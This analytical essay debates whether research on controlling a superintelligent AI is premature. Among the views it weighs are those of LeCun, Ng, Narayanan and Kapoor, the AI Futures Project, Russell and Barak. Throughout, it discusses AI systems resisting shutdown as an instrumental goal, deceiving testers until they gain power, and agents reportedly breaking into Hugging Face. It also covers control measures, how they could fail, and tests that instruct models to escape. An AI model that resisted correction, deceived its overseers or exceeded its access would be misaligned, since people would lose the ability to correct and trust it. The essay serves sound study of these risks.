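# Is it too early to work on controlling a superintelligence?

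## What the question asks, and where it came from

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every field of thought. Nobody has built one, though several large companies are trying. The *control problem* is how to make sure that a machine more capable than its makers does what they intend, and that they can correct or stop it when it doesn't. Scientists have raised the problem occasionally since the 1950s. Since about 2014 they have also argued publicly about when to work on it. Some think research is premature, while others think preparation could take longer than the time available after a warning.

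### The machine and the problem

A superintelligence has to outperform people in "almost every field", so a pocket calculator, which beats everybody at arithmetic, does not qualify. Neither does AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replies in an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that this reasoning does not help chimpanzees, even though it implies that people are not smarter than they are, since chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory.

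That reply is good enough for the control problem, which requires only that a machine be well ahead in the abilities that decide who gets their way, such as planning, invention and persuasion, even if there is no single scale of intelligence. Kelly's point does suggest, though, that a machine could be far ahead in some of those abilities and behind in others for years, in which case superintelligence would not arrive on any particular day.

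The control problem has two parts that are easy to confuse. *Alignment* means that the machine has the goals its makers intended. *Control*, in the narrow sense, means that the makers can correct or stop it. Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling program to shorten its waiting list, and the program does so by removing patients from the list. Alignment has failed, but if the managers notice, halt the program and put the patients back, they still have control. A machine could also have exactly the goals its makers intended but no working off-switch, which is fine as long as those goals are the right ones.

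With ordinary software, control makes up for failures of alignment. If people give the software the wrong goal, they can see the damage and correct the software. This might not work with a superintelligence, because a sufficiently capable machine could foresee the correction and prevent it. People disagree about whether it *would* do so.

### How today's systems are made

The AI systems behind the current debate are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers first train to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the piece that actually came next and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that piece. The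 penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of text.

The resulting model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. So developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its score becomes the reward. For mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the steps in the attempts that passed more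 likely.

Finally, developers put the model in a loop. Software gives the model a task and some tools, such as a browser or a command line. When the model writes a command, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again to get the next step. A model that takes many steps by itself like this is called an *AI agent*.

Developers choose the text, the tasks and the reward used in this process, but they never write down a goal that the finished system then holds. They have to find out afterwards what the network pursues, if "pursuing" is even the right word. Much of the older writing on superintelligence instead assumed a machine with an explicit *objective*, a quantity or condition that its builders set it to bring about. Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI. An argument that is sound for a machine with a written objective may need changes before it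 applies to a trained network, and people on both sides sometimes apply it unchanged.

### Three meanings of "premature"

To call the control of superintelligence a research priority is to say that the next researcher or dollar should go to it rather than to the best alternative. This is a matter of degree, so neither side has to show that everyone should work on control or that no one should. Someone who calls the research premature may mean that superintelligence is too far off, that nothing useful can be done about it yet, or that other work deserves the resources more. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

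One objection is that superintelligence is too far off to work on now. Russell quotes Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher, comparing worry about superintelligence to worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". An engineer asked to design an air supply for a crowded Mars might know how to do it and have nothing better to do, but still decline solely because nobody will need the plans for two hundred years and whoever needs them can draw them then.

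A second researcher might expect superintelligence within five years and think that nothing matters more. She could still believe that it will use a design no one has invented yet, so anyone testing safety methods today is testing them on the wrong kind of system. She thinks there is nothing useful to do yet, and a shorter forecast would worry her more without changing her mind.

The objection that other work matters more is probably the most common one in politics. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports it in its usual form, that talk of doomsday draws attention away from the technology's more immediate effects. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who once worked on safety at OpenAI, makes a more technical version of it. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, citing *WIRED*, reports her view that people often discuss extinction without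 quantifiable evidence, while concrete dangers such as language models in nuclear operations need rigorous evaluation. An engineer could accept her priorities without sharing her doubts about the evidence. He could agree that superintelligence may come soon and that useful experiments can already be done, and still assign the next recruit to evaluating models used in nuclear operations.

These complaints call for different evidence. A forecast can help estimate how far off superintelligence is, but it reveals little about whether anything useful can be done now. A single example of early work that later proved useful would answer the researcher who sees nothing to do, but not the nuclear engineer, who never denied that such work was possible. His view depends on how much another researcher would add in each field, and people in this dispute rarely put numbers on that comparison.

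### From Turing to the present dispute

Alan Turing (1951) suggested in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme, that we might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then we ought to feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought that such machines, if they came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and that this was near enough to justify some anxiety.

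Nine years later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), could point to existing checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that people might understand a fast machine too late to stop it, so they had better be sure of the purpose they put into it.

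I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers). Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because it leaves the control problem for the machine to solve.

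For decades afterwards, the idea appeared more often in fiction than in research. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a public lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) calls HAL 9000, the malign spaceship computer in Kubrick's *2001*, the best-known example. The shift came in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control and might take over the world to accomplish its goals. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. In January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI researchers signed an open letter that called for research on the pitfalls of AI as well as its benefits.

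The replies came quickly, and Russell's 2019 article collects many of them. Ng said the danger was too far away. A report by AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, said superhuman robots were probably not possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, said a machine would have no urge to dominate or preserve itself unless somebody built one in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Pinker added that the safety culture of advanced societies would deal with serious risks as they came up.

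Russell had an answer for each. His answer most relevant to timing imagines an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody can say in advance how long the work will take. The example is fair up to a point, but it assumes a good deal in his favor. Astronomers can see an asteroid and compute its path, while Ng in 2015 would have denied that anyone had seen a comparable threat from superintelligence.

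In 2026 the dispute resumed, with different people arguing for worry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he pointed to early signs of AI systems improving themselves and to a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all agreed that the pace needed to slow. Amodei wanted companies to use the time they gained to work on safeguards, alignment and independent oversight. He did not want a halt or a moratorium, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sounds Alarm Over Pace Of AI Development*.

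Asking for a slower pace is different from asking for earlier research, but both rest on the premise that safety work needs more time than the current pace allows. Amodei, who is now calling for caution, also believes that such a call can come too early. Musk signed a call for a pause in 2023, which many in the industry rejected. Amodei said the models of that time were not powerful enough to act coherently as agents in the world, or to be capable of much deception or hacking.

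LeCun, who has since left Meta, had not changed his mind. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and blames the summer's incidents on bad system design. Michael Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, told the French newspaper *Libération* much the same, calling superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and dismissing calls for a slowdown as theatre (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Pinker also returned to the debate, exchanging open letters with the blogger Scott Alexander. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

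Much of the 2026 argument is about motive. Jordan thinks the companies want cover before they sell shares to the public, and the investor David Sacks was quick to question Amodei's reasons. They may be right, but motive does little to settle the question, because people can be right or wrong about what a product will do whether or not they profit from it.

### Where the two sides part

The answer depends on four disputed points. The most obvious is when a superintelligence might arrive, on which people differ by decades. The date means little until it is compared with the *lead time*, the time needed to find, test and put in place a solution, counted from the start of serious work. For a superintelligence thirty years away, the work is already urgent if a solution takes forty years, but can wait if it takes five.

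LeCun and Pinker expect a machine to resist its makers only if someone gives it the drive to. Russell expects resistance from a machine with almost any objective, because staying switched on would help it achieve nearly any other goal. An aim that is useful in this way is usually called an *instrumental goal*.

The disagreement about goal formation is newer, and it comes from the way developers now build these systems. Because developers don't write the goals in directly, training might produce the intended goals, similar goals that lead to different behavior in unfamiliar situations, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal. Experiments and the incidents of 2026 are relevant to this question.

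The last concerns whether research done before anyone knows the machine's design will still be useful once they do. People often leave this out, but it can overturn the answer the other three seem to give. Someone who expects a dangerous machine in ten years, but thinks nothing learned on today's systems will carry over to it, has a reason to wait. Someone who expects it in sixty years, but thinks the basic ideas take fifty to mature, has little time to spare.

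## The case for waiting

People who would put off research on controlling a superintelligence mostly give one of two reasons. LeCun and Ng say that engineers can't make a machine safe before they have at least a design for it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, say that engineers already have the controls a very capable AI will need. The reasons are independent, so someone who expects very capable machines soon can reject LeCun and Ng's argument and still accept Narayanan and Kapoor's.

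### Turbojets and decades of refinement

LeCun gave the best-known version of his argument in an interview with TIME, *Yann LeCun*, when he was still chief AI scientist at Meta. He was answering the fear that a superintelligence built slightly wrong would escape its makers' control as soon as they switched it on. He compared this to somebody in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people on board without testing it, which he said nobody would be stupid enough to do. "It took decades for airliners to become super safe," he said, and the work involved mechanical engineering and thermodynamics that few outsiders could follow. He argued that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to explode, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. In his view, engineers haven't begun to do this for AI because "we don't even have a good design for a superintelligent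 AI system yet."

The argument has five premises:

1. What makes a machine safe depends on its particular design.
2. Nobody has a credible design for a superintelligence.
3. People build machines, so a superintelligence can't turn up without engineers having worked on it at every stage.
4. Progress is gradual, so there will be weaker versions to learn from before there is a strong one.
5. Engineers find and correct a machine's errors by refining it over decades.

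If all five are true, researchers who want to control a superintelligence have nothing to work on today and will have time later.

LeCun still thinks it is too early. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (roughly, "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"), reports that he told a meeting in Seoul on 12 October that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule people. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. This is a stronger claim than he made in the TIME interview, where he used jets as an example of something that took decades to get right.

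The history of jets supports him on the importance of design. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, to simulate flights, until the metal tore. They traced the failure to metal fatigue, which had started where stress concentrated around openings in the skin. Nobody could have found that fault in 1930, because there was no pressurized jet cabin to test. But engineers had studied metal fatigue since railway axles began to snap in the nineteenth century, so some of the knowledge the investigators needed was much older than the aircraft.

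LeCun doesn't hold to the premise consistently himself. He told TIME that he had thought about safety for years and saw a way to get it, which is to hard-wire a set of objectives so that the system, by construction, cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He thinks designing the guardrails is somewhat like designing laws for people. If he is right, he already knows something useful about the safety of a machine that nobody has designed, and researchers could start today on whether such guardrails hold. (People have been writing laws for one another for thousands of years and still find loopholes.)

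Whether people think a design exists depends mostly on their view of LLMs, which LeCun believes won't lead to truly intelligent machines. If he is wrong and some descendant of today's AI agents becomes the superintelligence, then engineers have had an early draft of the design for several years, and by his own argument they should start refining it now. The turbojet comparison therefore won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share his view of LLMs.

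The best answer to Russell's asteroid analogy is that people build machines. Unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence will arrive only if somebody finishes building it, and whoever is building it can stop. But developers build a training process and then have to find out what the trained network does, so they are partly in the position of an astronomer observing an asteroid. Several rival companies in more than one country are also building these systems, and one may carry on when another stops.

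People disagree less about gradual progress than LeCun's remarks in Seoul suggest. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to transform the world within about a decade, doesn't predict a sudden jump either. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, members of the group say progress will be continuous but speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one next to it but nobody would want to ski down.

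LeCun's argument works only if progress is slow compared with the speed of repair. Suppose a new generation of a machine comes out every ten years, and its makers need two years to find and fix the worst faults. They then have eight years with a machine they understand before the next one arrives. If a new generation comes out every six months and repairs still take two years, four newer generations will be in use by the time the makers have fixed the first, even if progress is smooth. Airliners were closer to the ten-year case. AI developers now release new models every few months, although many of these are small changes and some faults can be patched in days.

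TIME's editors evidently thought the premise about refinement was incomplete, because they added a note to the interview saying that the trial and error that made aviation safe had killed thousands of passengers. Engineers could at least study the wreckage and build a better aircraft, but people who want to start now say no one would get that chance after a superintelligence failed.

### Overpopulation on Mars

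Ng's remark about Mars was about productivity as well as distance, though people usually quote it as a point about distance. The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI) reproduces a longer version. Ng imagined a Martian colony hundreds of years from now, with people dying of pollution, and a critic asking how he could fail to care. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He said AI that turns evil might be hundreds or thousands of years off, so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively. One commenter noted that not seeing a fruitful open problem is a separate objection from distance.

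Ng's third objection, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, was that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom" when they should be dealing with lost jobs. So he thinks the research is premature in all three senses.

Some of Ng's reasons look weaker now. At Baidu, he said that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which means learning from examples that people have labeled, and that labeled data was in short supply. He was excited about learning without labels and hoped for a breakthrough, but said "none of us can predict when there will be one". LLMs, which learn mostly from unlabeled text, were arguably that breakthrough, and they came within a few years. If researchers can't predict breakthroughs, Ng had little reason to speak of hundreds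 of years, though this doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

Russell replied that Ng had picked the wrong comparison. Companies and governments are already spending heavily to make AI more capable, so Russell thinks a better comparison is planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

Ng and Russell describe different kinds of problems. Overpopulation builds up over generations, so the colonists can see it coming, and they will have better tools than anyone has now. But they need air from the first day. If the problems with superintelligence build up slowly after it arrives, Ng is right to leave them to the people living then. If they begin on arrival, someone has to prepare beforehand, and the remaining question is how far ahead. Russell also assumes that people are already building the rocket. Ng would have denied this at the time, but it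 is harder to deny now that several large companies are trying to build a superintelligence.

### Slow engineering and loud talk

Rodney Brooks has spent much of his career watching engineers miss deadlines, and one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into people's homes. His *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) reviews how far the technologies of 2018 have come. Waymo's driverless taxis still rely on people. Passengers can call human agents, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers shut doors left open. In 2018 Brooks thought that robots able to help old people out of bed, wash them and take them to the toilet would not arrive before 2028, and he has yet to see a robot do any of these things reliably. He adds that unexpected outside events usually delay a new technology and only occasionally speed it up.

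If superintelligence follows this pattern, there will be plenty of warning and many half-working versions to practice on. But Brooks's examples are mostly machines that have to cope with streets, stairs and bathrooms, and a machine could plan, persuade people and break into computers without moving through the physical world. If engineering projects run years late, as they have in his experience, a project to make superintelligence controllable will probably run late too, which is a reason to start it earlier.

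In Cerf's interview, Michael Jordan says that making superintelligence the dominant subject is very harmful to young people and to the development of technology. He doesn't mind people discussing it behind the scenes, because he thinks society needs to talk about far-fetched things from time to time. He says many of the worried young employees at AI companies are not really engineers and have never worked where people build real products with discipline. He blames this summer's incidents on bad engineering practice, and says chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong.

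Chemical engineers do set off runaway reactions on purpose, but in small sealed test cells rather than in the plant, to learn the temperature at which a reaction becomes uncontrollable. Presumably Jordan would like AI companies to work the same way, but that would be a kind of safety research. He also speaks more kindly of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who is very worried about AI, because Bengio works directly on safety. Jordan seems to object more to a kind of talk than to early research.

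The talk doesn't seem to have taken many people away from ordinary engineering problems. The AI Futures Project estimates that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the major AI conferences. It also counts over 400 people working on bias, privacy and fairness at Microsoft in 2024, against perhaps 125 alignment researchers at all companies combined. The alignment figure is a quarter of a total that somebody projected in 2022, and the AI Futures Project has an interest in the comparison. But the true number would have to be more than three times as high to exceed the Microsoft count. These figures don't measure the effect on headlines or on students' ambitions, and Jordan could be right about those.

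### Ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word allows for enormous change if it comes over decades. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if they expect machines that can stand in for people in much of human work, even a few decades from now. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. Their case might therefore hold even if someone found the design next year, which would defeat LeCun's.

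Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish *capability*, what a system is able to do, from *power*, the ability to modify one's environment. A chess program can beat any grandmaster but has no way to spend money or open a door. On their account, people could lose control in two steps. First, AI systems gain more power as they become more capable, and then a powerful system acts against human interests. Those who fear superintelligence see no hope of preventing the first step, so they try to prevent the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first by keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

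Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine needs power to cause a catastrophe, and capability does not bring power by itself.
2. People decide how much power a system gets, and they hand it over slowly, after tests.
3. Controls that engineers already use can limit that power, whatever the system's goals are.
4. People working with AI will remain about as capable as AI working alone.

It follows that nobody has to solve the alignment of a superintelligence before using very capable machines.

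Most of the controls they list come from computer security and from system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents in complex systems. For example, an AI agent might pay a company's suppliers. Under the rule of *least privilege*, it can prepare payments to approved suppliers but cannot add a supplier or read the payroll. A *circuit breaker* freezes all payments once the hourly total passes a set limit, and a *fail-safe* leaves the money where it is if the agent crashes. The company delays each payment by a day so that a clerk can cancel it. Monitoring software warns the clerk when the pattern of payments changes, and auditors check a sample every month. These controls don't require anyone to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

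Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have one model check another's proposed actions, or use simple, reliable systems to control more capable ones, than have a person approve every action. They expect that the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or that the company would lose out to a less careful competitor. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as factory work came to consist of watching machines.

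One argument for waiting is that people will hand over power slowly, because they won't trust an AI with important work if it fails at simpler tasks. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody put it in charge of something important. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They say such failures are why organizations that make decisions of this kind still mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old. In self-driving cars, Waymo, which was careful, is ahead, while Cruise and Uber, which took more risks, have dropped out. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and they concede that market pressure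 didn't make social media safe, because it is hard to show which harms a feed has caused.

A system might also behave well in tests and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for it and can examine a model's internals, and better AI will also be better at catching deception.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment as a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the matter. Only more measurements could have settled it, so the fact that a risk is speculative is a poor reason to put off research, and they don't use it as one. They list funding for research on AI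 risks among the policies that help whatever AI turns out to be, though they would like more of the money to go to neglected questions, such as how criminals use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are much more opposed to policies that assume superintelligence, especially *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licenses, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. If a superintelligence is coming, nonproliferation makes sense because governments can watch a few owners more easily than many. If AI is a normal technology, it concentrates power in a few companies and leaves society exposed when a model leaks or someone learns to train one cheaply. They prefer *resilience*, the capacity to deal with harm wherever it comes from, through stronger computer security, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that some measures they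 favor, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

Their best example is in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find security flaws in software on a scale no person can match. Defenders put this superhuman capability to good use, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do, and it became a standard means of defense.

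The same May essay, which is mainly about misuse, is less reassuring about whether governments will do their part. In slides for his *AI as Normal Technology* talk, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks with the words "We have work to do but we're on track." The essay, however, doesn't expect a smooth transition by default. Ordinary controls protect only those who install them, and the essay warns that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended. It also calls governments' record on resilience underwhelming.

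### The objections of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project objects first to the idea that people hand over power slowly. It thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful adopters, although the boldest ones determine how fast this happens. Hospitals may have no good AI tool for sepsis, but 76 percent of doctors in one survey used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospitals. After an untested update in 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Its owners took it down briefly, and people went on asking it questions once it was back. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to count hours of use. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Both sets of figures may be correct, but neither measures how much access people give these systems, which is what matters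 for control.

The group cares most about adoption by the AI companies themselves, which don't need a hospital board's approval. It expects these companies to use AI to build better AI, and capabilities to rise very fast as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They thought the field was nowhere near this kind of self-improvement (a year later, Amodei said he saw early signs of it). More importantly, they don't think it would change the outcome, because many limits on an AI's power are external, and a system can't remove those by redesigning itself. They also say benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, rather than when they develop it. That is harder to believe after this summer, when agents that OpenAI was running in its own experiments broke into Hugging Face.

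The two sides also disagree about how far AI could surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. They think that in many areas, including political forecasting, trained people are already close to the best possible performance, because the remaining error is due to chance. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level, since people did not evolve specifically to forecast well. It suggests that people in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, whom the best amateur forecasters later outperformed. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never proposed a biological limit. They say that people get better at forecasting as their tools improve, and that AI is one of those tools.

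This reply counts a team of people and AI as the human side of the comparison. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess the human member of such a team can do little better than defer to the machine. If the same becomes true in planning or computer security, the team will be only as trustworthy as its AI, and people will still need alignment to know that they can trust it.

The most serious objection is that the controls may not work on a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, that a good password will stop any attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing will stop. Ordinary computer security assumes that you know which people and programs you can trust. Spy agencies can't assume this, so besides securing their computers they work hard to make sure that their own staff are loyal. The group thinks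 controls are valuable while AI is near the human level, because they gain time, but doesn't expect them to hold against something far more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they thought the two sides were talking past each other, but they repeated that control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They are probably right about systems that don't try to get around their controls. The Mossad comparison assumes a machine that has turned against its owners, and many people deny that this would happen. But if a machine did turn against its owners and was much more capable than they were, it is hard to see how the record of payment limits and circuit breakers would justify the same confidence.

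The AI Futures Project points out that nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as an example of a non-speculative risk, is not much easier to estimate than the risks they call speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent. The group also recalls the first days of March 2020, when some people still thought a pandemic was too speculative to act on. It says that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if there were none. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite recommend acting that way, and the group acknowledges that it is reading a recommendation into what they wrote. It describes them as about 75 percent allies, since both sides want more transparency from AI companies and a duty to report incidents.

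### Pinker's culture of safety

Pinker expects the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with serious risks, and thinks that raising the alarm does more harm than good. Russell answered that a working safety culture consists of people who point out how things might fail and then find ways to prevent it. If Russell is right, enough engineers must ignore Pinker's advice for Pinker's prediction to come true. Pinker could reply that enough of them already do, but he would then be arguing about how many people should work on the problem, not whether anyone should.

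A culture of safety also tends to develop late. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarizing Narayanan and Kapoor's reading of history, says technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as meatpacking and coal mining did. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the automobile, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. This history gives Pinker good reason to expect a culture of safety eventually, but less reason to expect one before accidents happen.

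### Which premises can be tested

Much of this can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A tournament between AI systems and trained teams using simple tools, scored after the events, could test the forecasting claim. Persuasion is harder to test ethically. Narayanan and Kapoor have already said that persuading people to donate a £20 bonus proves little, because people often give to charity anyway.

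Experimenters can also test controls by restricting a capable model's permissions, monitoring it, instructing it to get out, and counting how often it succeeds. One such test would reveal little about a far more capable system, but repeating it with each new generation would show whether the controls were keeping up. Developers could publish how long they take to fix serious faults, and others could compare this with the time between models to check whether progress is as gradual as LeCun's argument requires. Surveys of adoption could record what permissions people give AI systems as well as how many hours they use them.

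The claim that safety depends on a particular design is also partly testable, since researchers can take a method that worked on one kind of system and try it on the next. Whether anyone already has an early version of the right design is a factual question too, but the evidence is still coming in. People obviously build machines, but it takes experiments to find out how well the builders can predict what a trained network will do.

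The premise about decades of refinement is the hardest to test in advance. Engineers know it held for jets because they kept building them after some crashed. Failures in weaker AI systems can show how quickly developers notice and repair a fault, but in those cases the developers are still able to repair it. LeCun's critics doubt that they would be able to after a superintelligence failed.

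## The case for starting now

People who want research on control to start now believe that a solution could take a long time to find, that people are bad at stating what they want, and that some mistakes with a machine more capable than its makers would be permanent. They don't have to believe that superintelligence is near. The belief about permanent mistakes matters most, because without it, the owners could soon correct a badly stated goal, and LeCun's decades of refinement would look like a sensible plan.

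### How long a solution takes

Russell imagined an asteroid that would hit Earth in fifty years. He expected an emergency project to begin at once, because nobody would know how long it would take to develop a way to deflect it. If people knew the work would take exactly eight years, they could wait a few decades before starting. Since they don't know, they have to allow for the possibility that it will take forty.

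This argument is weaker against Ng, who spoke of hundreds or thousands of years. Work would need to start three centuries ahead only if a solution took extraordinarily long to find. The argument is stronger against LeCun, who wrote on Facebook in February 2016 that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and that any risk of one was at least a few decades off. He thought one would require a whole series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off.

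In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) agreed that superintelligence was probably a few decades away. Luke Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the control problem. He said that he and Bostrom had been giving similar dates all along, and complained that LeCun wrote as though he were disagreeing with someone. Muehlhauser doesn't explain why a danger decades away deserves work today, but his reply makes sense only if the work might take decades too.

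Aviation offers some evidence about how long safety takes. According to Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometer roughly a hundredfold. Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was also working at OpenAI, expected in January 2025 that AI would reach roughly human-level technical ability within two to four years. LeCun finds the history of aviation reassuring, but Barak finds it alarming because "we don't have 50 years."

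Even a finished solution can take decades to spread. Barak's example is MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file so that anyone can check whether the file has changed. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004. Many systems were still using it in 2020, although better methods had existed for most of that time.

Barak wants AI to help with safety research but doesn't expect anyone to build an expert AI researcher and have it solve alignment before powerful agents are deployed. AI abilities arrive unevenly and rival companies deploy them as they come, so by the time there is a superhuman safety researcher, AI will already be running things that can do great harm. Some of the work also has to be done beforehand. For example, an AI that finds flaws in software is little help if nobody has built a way to send out repairs that computers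 can verify.

Nate Soares, who now runs MIRI, recalls in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that people in 2005 said general intelligence was at least 20 years away. He thinks they were right, but the 20 years passed and nobody solved alignment. MIRI held workshops for eminent mathematicians, but few of them took on the problem. Its researchers looked for a simple mathematical model of a machine that lets its makers redirect it after they have given it the wrong goal, and they kept finding flaws in the proposed solutions. Soares eventually stopped doing the research because the rest of AI was moving much faster.

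Twenty years of disappointing results are a reason to think the lead time is long, though not a very strong one, since only a handful of people worked on the problem. Someone who thinks that nothing useful can be done before there is a design for a superintelligence would also have predicted these results.

### Getting what you asked for

Wiener feared that the purpose people put into a fast machine would be only "a colorful imitation" of the one they wanted, and he illustrated this partly with fairy tales and ghost stories. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Russell adds the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that his food did too.

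Wiener's bottle factory is a more ordinary example. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity, and it fills his warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he is bankrupt. Even machinery without malice or intelligence can ruin him because he recognizes the problem too late.

Russell makes the general point mathematically, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes against LeCun. If a system optimizes a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. One of those variables may be something that people care about.

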